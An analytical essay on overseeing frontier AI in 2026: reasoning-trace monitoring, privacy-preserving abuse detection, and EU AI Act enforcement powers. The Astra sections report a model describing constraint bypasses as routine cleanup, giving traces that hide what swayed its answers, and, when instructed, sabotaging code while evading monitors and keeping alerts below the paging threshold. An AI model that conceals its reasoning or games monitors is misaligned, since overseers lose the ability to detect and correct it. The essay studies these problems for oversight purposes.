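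On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before it continues a major training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Training a model against its reasoning traces can make them less informative.

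Withholding reasoning traces from graders makes grading cruder, because graders have less information about why a model acted as it did. A grader that sees only a finished program may give full marks to a model that cheated, even if the model plainly admitted this in its trace. OpenAI accepts this loss so that monitors, which watch for misbehaviour but do not score it, can keep reading traces that training has not shaped.

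The arrangement resembles Stuntz's proposal to let the police see more but do less with what they saw. His limits would have protected the people under investigation, whereas OpenAI's limit protects the traces' value as evidence, much of which is lost once a model has learned to write them for a grader.

OpenAI had tried to follow a similar policy before it published the guidelines, but in May 2026 it announced that it had found a limited amount of accidental grading of traces, which affected models it had already released. It had corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the traces had become less revealing, according to a copy of the announcement in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reader mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The episode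 suggests that a rule on use is harder to police than a rule on access. Apollo knew at once that it couldn't read Sol's traces, but outsiders learned that graders had seen traces only because OpenAI checked and told them.

Some people who value traces don't want an absolute rule against training them. Korbak and colleagues noted that scoring a model's reasoning might teach it to reason more safely, and worried that firm promises to leave traces alone could rule out better safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid training traces to "look nice", but only "all else equal". A ban also may not be enough to preserve the traces, because training can affect them indirectly even when no grader sees them, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out.

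### Astra's less revealing traces

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its traces and better able to control what it wrote there. Nobody had restricted access to these traces. OpenAI could read all of them but learned less from them than from Sol's.

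Korbak and colleagues had given two reasons why a trace might reveal anything. The first is that models often write down reasoning even when they don't need to. The second is that some problems require it. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information cannot return from a later layer to an earlier one unless the model writes a word and reads it back in. The model therefore has to write down some of its steps when a problem takes more successive steps than the layers allow.

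Astra seems to need its reasoning traces less than earlier models did. In OpenAI's tests with reasoning switched off, it could do many more tasks than they could. The UK institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. If a model can misbehave without writing anything first, monitors can examine only its actions. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers a version with reasoning switched off.

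Even with reasoning on, Astra wrote shorter traces than Sol, and more of them were empty or nearly so. This explains most of the decline in the standard tests. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the difference largely disappeared in several tests but remained in two. In one of those two, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Wording also had a small effect. In a set of impossible programming tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint.

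OpenAI measured how well the models could control their reasoning traces by telling them to write the traces in arbitrary ways, such as using only lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. A model that can follow such instructions could, in principle, also write its reasoning to mislead. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI was fairly confident that graders reading the traces were not a significant cause, and was still looking for the explanation.

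The table shows the standard tests alongside a separate test in which OpenAI told the models to secretly commit sabotage during ordinary programming work.

| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard tests | Result of the sabotage test |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only | Harder to monitor, with a smaller gap for long traces | Astra escaped detection much more often than Sol |
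| Actions and answers only | Easier to monitor | Monitors that saw actions did far better than those that saw only traces |
| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths | Astra almost never escaped a monitor set to catch as much as possible |

The improvement in the middle row is smaller than it looks. It was real in two of the standard tests, one of them on patients' opinions. Astra's final answers there acknowledged more openly what had influenced them, and so revealed something that the trace left out. But in another test Astra scored better only because it hid its misconduct more clumsily, and in two more the difference came mainly from monitors' mistakes about Sol.

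In the sabotage test, actions revealed more than traces, which reverses the usual ranking. This is probably because OpenAI had instructed the models to hide what they were doing. A model can leave a plan out of its trace, but it has to act to carry out the sabotage. Traces seem most useful when a model isn't trying to hide anything, and actions when it is, so the two are complements for an overseer who doesn't know which kind of model it has.

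Detection alone may not be enough, because OpenAI's working system ranks alerts by urgency and pages the security team only for the highest rank. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that rank. OpenAI stressed that it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring in these tests, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol in its alignment tests.

Astra uses looped Transformers, according to Fortune (2026). These run their input through the same layers several times, which allows more reasoning before the model has to write anything down. OpenAI was quite confident that this architecture was not the particular cause of Astra's greater control over its traces. Some outside experts worried more about the precedent for later models, since other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,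 urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

The Frontier Model Forum advised in January that developers should, all else equal, prefer designs that need written reasoning until tools for reading model internals give similar insight. The auditing experiments indicate that those tools do not yet do so. A developer that adopts a more opaque design to save money can therefore weaken trace reading for every overseer, including itself, without restricting anyone's access.

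### Replacement or supplement

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring during the summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-stage system. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events.

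OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing required for the activity it monitors. It covers training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra inside the company after deciding on August 7 that the model might have critical hacking abilities. With the public release, OpenAI added similar monitoring for customers' use of Astra with tools.

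These additions supplement trace reading. OpenAI described them in August under the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring", and the production monitor for Astra reads traces, actions and outputs together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still includes a model's reasoning among the things monitors rely on. The company gave the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for the expansion, and nothing suggests that it turned to activations because traces had become less useful.

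The additions are not obviously cruder either. Activation classifiers use internal states of the model that no trace reader sees, although harmless quirks have triggered similar detectors in auditing experiments. If the classifiers determine which cases investigators see, any case the classifiers miss may never be examined more closely. The clearest added burden falls on customers, because the monitoring covers every task in which Astra uses tools, even innocent ones, and somewhat reduces users' privacy.

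Outside evaluators are in a weaker position than OpenAI. Those who may read Astra's traces but not its activations now learn less from the traces and cannot run the classifiers that might make up for the loss. They would have to rely more on Astra's actions, which reveal less. A change in the model, rather than any rule, would have caused that shift. Goodfire, another of the four assessors that signed agreements in November, is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, so at least one outsider should have an alternative.

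A real replacement for monitoring traces may come later. In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that monitoring need not depend on traces and could use activations, "confessions" in which a model reports its own misconduct, or a mixture of methods. OpenAI expected that if later models showed a similar decline, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but did not specify the limit.

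In a proposal reported in the press by December 1, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested common limits on AI capability that a company's models could pass only after the company demonstrated adequate safeguards. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the test to focus on how well people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Under such a rule, a developer whose models' traces stopped being informative would have to find another effective monitoring method or hold back its next model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

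## User conversations and the alternatives to reading them

Providers examine users' conversations to find the few people who want help with fraud or hacking. The limits on this oversight come largely from contracts. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy an AI service unless the provider promises not to store what its staff type. According to the substitution argument, a provider bound by such a promise will turn to methods that need no stored conversations, such as checking who its customers are or refusing whole subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this problem in 2026, and their published terms show much of their response.

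### What providers keep

A provider's computers have to process every request in readable form for the model to answer it. This makes a chatbot different from an encrypted messaging service, whose owner never sees the messages. Providers can choose only how long they store the text afterwards and which employees may open it.

When a business connects its own software to OpenAI's models through the API, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days by default. These may contain the customer's prompts, the model's answers, and data derived from them, such as the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. ChatGPT conversations stay in a consumer's account until the consumer deletes them, after which OpenAI normally erases them within 30 days.

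API customers can apply for zero data retention. If OpenAI approves, it leaves their prompts and answers out of the abuse logs and does not store them after processing a request. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that this protection has never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Go and Pro).

Even zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected cases for manual review, since American law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models after giving written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may store and read conversations that its classifiers flag, but only when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

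Under zero retention, classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but they cannot compare it with last week's requests or with those from other accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons this matters. Someone may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A spying or extortion campaign may consist of requests that look ordinary individually.

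OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. With this rule and the approval step, OpenAI knows more about these customers than about others, but less about their conversations. This is a mild form of the switch from checking what people write to checking who they are, as predicted by the substitution argument.

### The order to keep deleted chats

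In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. ChatGPT's logs might contain passages from those articles, so in May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer ChatGPT, including chats that users had deleted themselves, and most API traffic. It did not cover API customers whose data OpenAI did not retain.

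OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. In October Wang ended the duty to save new chats, effective September 26, though OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved. The parties then disputed how much of the material the news organisations could see. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

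The preservation order made OpenAI store more conversations for reasons unrelated to safety, so it does not test the substitution argument, but it helps explain why customers want the restriction. If a provider stores conversations to catch criminals, a court can make it keep them for a copyright dispute. A customer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a promise to store nothing protects the customer better than a promise to handle stored conversations carefully.

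### A refusal, then a new method

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its most capable new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers with zero retention could keep using older models under their existing terms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, marked Fable 5 as "unavailable" to accounts that had not agreed to let AWS share data with Anthropic.

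Anthropic responded to a limit on monitoring by withholding the service. The customers who lost access had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic had tried to ease concerns about the stored data by limiting who could read it. By default, none of its employees could. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found retention hard to accept. Some work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders however well they are supervised.

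OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find something, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff do not see the conversation. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

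Anthropic followed in September with a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. The software analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the customer has to employ people to handle these warnings.

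The table compares these arrangements, leaving aside the exception for suspected child abuse images.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who may read a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not stored by OpenAI | Nobody at OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps those that its classifiers flag | OpenAI's reviewers |
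| Anthropic, default for its strongest models | Stored for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer |

This is clear evidence that a restriction can lead to a less intrusive method. Anthropic says it built the new system because its customers had difficulty with retention, and OpenAI gives much the same reason for its own. Bargaining power also mattered, since the customers who objected included the largest American banks and could turn to a rival supplier. Anthropic continued to store consumers' conversations.

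CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum retention period. Eligible customers could use zero retention for a limited time, but only with the Fable models and for their own internal business applications. Anthropic presented this as an interim measure while it phased in the new system.

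Neither company's announcement gives figures for how much misuse its system catches. Sending warnings to the customer should work well when someone has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants the thief caught as much as Anthropic does. It would work badly if the customer's own managers were behind the misuse.

### Clio and the view from above

Anthropic had developed a way to learn from conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only what groups of users were doing.

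Clio first has a model answer a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. It then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and uses a standard algorithm to group similar answers. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad heading such as writing assistance and move down to a specific one such as help with a dark comedy.

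Clio uses four barriers to keep private information out of its results. The first model leaves private details out of its answers, and Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. The model that writes the descriptions also has instructions to exclude private details. A last model reads the finished descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person or a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees.

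Researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the group descriptions that analysts would see. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

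Those results show that Clio can sort conversations by topic, which is easier than recognising abuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it removes two of the four barriers by keeping small groups and skipping the final check. The results can also lead back to individual accounts. A few authorised employees see them and may then read conversations that look suspicious. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio helped staff decide which accounts to investigate, and people still reviewed its findings.

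Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It can't help with the customers who caused the dispute over retention either, because Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero retention even from its safety searches.

Clio can make other methods less crude, however. Anthropic compared Clio's results with those of its safety classifiers and found harmless subjects that the classifiers often flagged, including help with job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic also found abuse that the classifiers missed. They had flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in one group, which involved unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

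In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, use the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, for their own research. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations, choosing the questions but seeing only the resulting categories and percentages. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns more generally that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. Aggregate analysis is therefore cruder than reading in that it reveals less, and it can mislead people who cannot check it.

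Researchers disagree about how well Clio protects privacy. Before Anthropic released the results of those studies, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from them and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that, in tests of a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats, an attacker who already knew a little about a patient could learn the patient's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical against the real system.

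Privacy was only one of Anthropic's reasons for building Clio. Tamkin and colleagues also mention the strain on people who read disturbing conversations and the volume of messages, which reaches millions a day. That volume would have required some kind of automated analysis even if users had not minded strangers reading their chats. Privacy better explains the four barriers, which make the results less detailed and would otherwise serve little purpose.

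### Checking people instead of words

A provider can also ask for a passport or proof of employment before answering certain requests, or refuse to discuss a whole subject with anyone. Neither method requires reading stored conversations, but both can affect many people who mean no harm.

Identity checks can turn away far more legitimate requests than a classifier wrongly flags, as an invented example shows. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that reads every request catches 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the 999,900 legitimate ones, or about 5,000. The provider could instead answer only users who have proved their identity. If this requirement also stopped 90 harmful requests, but 40 per cent of legitimate requests came from unverified users, it would turn away about 400,000 legitimate requests.

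| | Classifier | Identity gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 90 | 90 |
| Legitimate requests flagged or turned away | About 5,000 | About 400,000 |
| Requests that software reads to decide | 1,000,000 | None |

The two methods give the same protection, but the gate is much cruder because it burdens 80 times as many legitimate requests. It is less intrusive in one respect, because it reads nothing. But the people behind the other 600,000 or so legitimate requests had to identify themselves, and some of them may have minded that more than an automated scan.

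Only about one in 57 of the classifier's flags is correct. If staff read every flagged conversation, they will read about 5,000 harmless requests to find 90 harmful ones. Blocking every flagged request automatically would avoid that further loss of privacy but leave about 5,000 harmless requests unanswered. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have to judge such flags from a category and a severity level, unless the customer agreed to share more.

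Providers can reduce the burden of a gate by applying it only to dangerous subjects. In the example, if the gate covered 1.25 per cent of legitimate requests, or about 12,500, it would turn away 40 per cent of them. That is 5,000 requests, the same number that the classifier wrongly flags. Refusing the subject to everyone would turn away all 12,500. But the provider would need software that reads every request to tell whether it concerns the subject, so the gate would then depend on reading content.

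A zero-retention contract alone gives a provider little reason to replace the classifier with the gate, because the classifier can still check every request as it arrives. The gate becomes more attractive for stopping abuse that shows up only across many requests. Even then, monitoring can catch misuse that the gate misses. Anthropic reports attempted misuse by people who stole business customers' login details. Someone with a verified customer's password passes an identity check, and the provider may notice only because the account starts behaving strangely.

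### Astra's two levels of access

OpenAI uses both refusals and identity checks to restrict GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's report on the September 2026 launch, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also announced plans to give vetted users wider access and looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

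The public refusals burden people who have legitimate reasons to ask. A security engineer who wants to test her employer's network has to apply for access or use another model. If OpenAI had adopted the split because privacy rules stopped it from monitoring conversations, the split would be a good example of the substitution argument.

The evidence suggests another reason for the refusals. Two days before the release, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. The refusals also apply to ChatGPT subscribers, who cannot get zero retention and whose conversations OpenAI stores. OpenAI increased its monitoring of customers' use of Astra at the same time, so it was not replacing monitoring with refusals.

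Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for hacking and biology, and is open to anyone, while only approved partners may use Mythos. Anthropic introduced this division on the same day it began requiring conversations with both to be retained for 30 days. It had more access to its business customers' conversations than before, but still restricted the most dangerous abilities to people it had vetted.

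For requests about hacking, identity checks and monitoring are better described as complements than as substitutes, partly because a provider often cannot tell from a conversation whether a request is legitimate. An engineer testing her company's defences and a criminal attacking them may type the same words. Identity checks help the provider tell them apart, and monitoring helps it notice if an approved user goes beyond the agreed work.

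Privacy limits may still have had a small influence. OpenAI might have offered zero-retention customers more of Astra's abilities if it had already had a proven way to monitor those customers across requests. Nothing in its announcements indicates this, and it responded to the privacy problem by building Private Safety Processing.

### When protecting users also shuts out regulators

Methods that keep conversations from a provider's staff may also keep them from the authorities. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use protective technologies to escape or weaken regulation. They build on a 2003 analysis of file-sharing programs, which developers designed to exploit gaps in copyright law.

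Yew and Judge describe two ways a company can use technology to escape or influence regulation. In "avoidance", it puts its conduct outside an existing rule or makes a breach harder to detect. For example, a messaging company that encrypts its users' messages avoids the expense of finding and handing over their contents when investigators ask. In "change", a company uses technology to influence rules that nobody has written yet. Yew and Judge cite Dario Amodei's response to a proposed California law in 2024, in which he called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

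In the European Union's consultation on its AI Act, Google argued that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and that this would make it difficult to give authorities the direct access to datasets that the draft law required. Google was citing the protection of users as a reason against giving regulators that access.

The same objection applies to zero retention. OpenAI avoids having to answer demands for records it never kept, and the order in the *Times* case shows how burdensome such demands can be. The objection is weaker for Clio, which gives outsiders information they did not have before. But Anthropic decides which outsiders may use the tool and reviews the results before they see them. In the 2026 studies it removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups, mainly to hide how users had got around its safeguards.

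Yew and Judge do not deny that these technologies protect some people, and the best reply to their argument starts with that protection. A hospital's patients benefit when fewer strangers can read their records, whether or not the AI company also benefits. In the dispute over retention, Anthropic wanted to keep the data, but banks and other customers with their own legal duties of confidentiality resisted because they were trying to comply with regulation.

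This reply is stronger for some of the new systems than for others. If a bank stores its own conversations, an authority investigating the bank can demand them. An authority investigating OpenAI or Anthropic would find this harder, because it would have to approach the customers one by one. For customers on ordinary zero retention, the provider would usually have no stored conversations to hand over.

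## The EU AI Act's order of investigative powers

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator legal powers over AI developers that METR and other outside investigators lack. It arranges oversight methods in a rough order, from requesting documents to taking a model off the market, and sets conditions for each. This order and these conditions partly determine in advance what the regulator may do when one method fails.

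These powers apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and often underlie other companies' products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules through its AI Office. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that enforcement began on August 2, 2026.

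### From documents to the model

Article 91, in the Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model without first requesting documents in order to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

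*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out the details. Access may extend to the model's weights and the computers that run it, and may equal or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. Casper and colleagues had raised the danger that developers could prepare a model for the tests, and switching off the logging makes this harder. The Commission would specify the access it needs, whereas OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation.

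Article 93 covers what the Commission can require a provider to do, and Article 101 covers fines. The table shows the main condition for using each power.

| Power | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Any information beyond the required documentation must be necessary to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model | The information from requests is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
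| Require measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

The order is not strict. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 does not mention one as a condition for withdrawing the whole model. The July rules also let the Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

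The Act is stricter about access to the source code of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 74 lets national authorities see the code only if they need it to assess the system, and only after other tests and checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The rules on general-purpose models contain no requirement to try every milder method first.

At every stage, Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Outside experts must maintain secure systems, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the provider is entitled to see the evidence, but the Commission can redact other companies' secrets or show them only to named outside lawyers and experts. These confidentiality duties limit what officials may do with information after they obtain it, much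 as Stuntz suggested for the police.

### What happens when a provider refuses

If a provider withholds documents, the Commission can fine it, and can also treat the information as insufficient and evaluate the model. Evaluating a model is more intrusive than requesting documents and often reveals more, so losing the documents pushes oversight in the opposite direction from the one the substitution argument predicts. Evaluators would still miss information that isn't in the model, such as the minutes of a safety meeting.

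If a provider refuses access to its model, the Commission loses its most direct way of testing the provider's claims. It also cannot require measures against a systemic risk, because that power depends on an evaluation. Article 93 separately lets the Commission enforce the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping documentation and having a copyright policy, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. To enforce those duties, the Commission would have only fines and restrictions on the model's sale.

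Suppose a model gives criminals useful hacking advice only when it can use a certain software tool. An evaluation might find this, and the Commission could then require the provider to disable the tool. Without an evaluation, the Commission might know only that something was wrong and withdraw the model. If disabling the tool would have protected the public equally well, withdrawal is cruder in both senses, because the Commission learns nothing about the cause and harmless users lose the whole model.

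Fines are meant to prevent matters from getting that far. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for refusing access. It might still refuse if it expected a leak of its weights to cost more, which is one reason the confidentiality rules matter.

In Stuntz's account, police moved from houses to the street, although no judge had chosen street patrols as the replacement. The EU's legislators, by contrast, listed the available powers themselves, but they attached few explicit conditions to the most drastic one. General EU law still requires the Commission to act proportionately.

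An AI provider also has a reason to grant access that Stuntz's householder lacks. The householder loses nothing when the police turn to policing the street instead, but a provider that refuses access risks losing its European customers. Those customers would share the loss, although they had no part in the refusal.

The Commission has political reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a popular American model. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that Donald Trump regularly accuses the EU of using its rules to target American technology companies. Withdrawal would be easier to justify under the wording of Article 93 than ordering a repair, but it might be much harder politically. Both kinds of difficulty matter to an overseer choosing between the two measures.

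### Evaluators chosen by the provider

Outside evaluators, as well as the Commission, can test models. Providers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet their duties, and under the code they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. These evaluators normally work by agreement with the provider, unlike the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92.

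Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to work out what "appropriate" means in the code in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They say the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also get past test results, training data and the model's standing instructions where these suit the risk and the method. For monitoring after release, outsiders should have access to the model's reasoning traces and to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

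The code describes three standards of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues matched each standard to one of their own access levels.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning traces, versions without safety training | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, an outline of internal tests | Best practice |
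| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities of possible next words | Also detailed descriptions of internal test methods | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the code and think leading companies could readily provide AL2. The difference could matter a great deal for some audits, since AL2 permits the further training that worked best in the UK institute's sandbagging game. AL3 was still experimental when they wrote in January, and they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

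The shortfall in time may be the easiest to measure. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo had three days with Astra in 2026. These periods are far below the code's 20 business days, but they do not prove that anyone broke the code, which allows exceptions.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, evaluators limited to black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor even if they had all the training data. But they also suggest that a company that cannot give evaluators more time could partly make up for it with richer information or deeper access. Evaluators who can see the probabilities behind an answer, for instance, need to repeat a test fewer times. The claim is therefore best read as meaning that no aspect can fully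 replace another. It is based on earlier research and discussions with experts, and the auditing experiments suggest that whether one aspect can replace another depends on the fault.

They also describe forms of access that complement each other. Evaluators need time to use deeper access, so a team with only a few days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test results. A provider that restricts only the length of a test can therefore reduce the value of all the other access it gives.

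The Commission's rules may also make it harder for the experts who know the most to show that they are independent. When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude them, but it may count against groups such as METR and Apollo, which have learned about OpenAI's models partly through agreements with the company.

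### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while the law-firm article *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on Mondaq, dates them to August 29. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

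The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Mondaq article calls requests for information legally binding, and the wording of Article 91 supports this for general-purpose models. Article 91 requires the provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. For some other AI systems under the Act, by contrast, a provider may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply.

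The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's similar incidents led to closer questioning. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Because the companies had volunteered their information, the Commission still had reason to send formal questions first.

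Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in November that the largest companies had answered the first requests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on November 6, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

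Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A provider can therefore answer honestly and still leave the Commission with too little information. This would be a reason to examine the model or the company's records more closely, even if the provider had cooperated.

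KultureGeek reported that the Commission received replies on November 24. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal proceedings might begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information.

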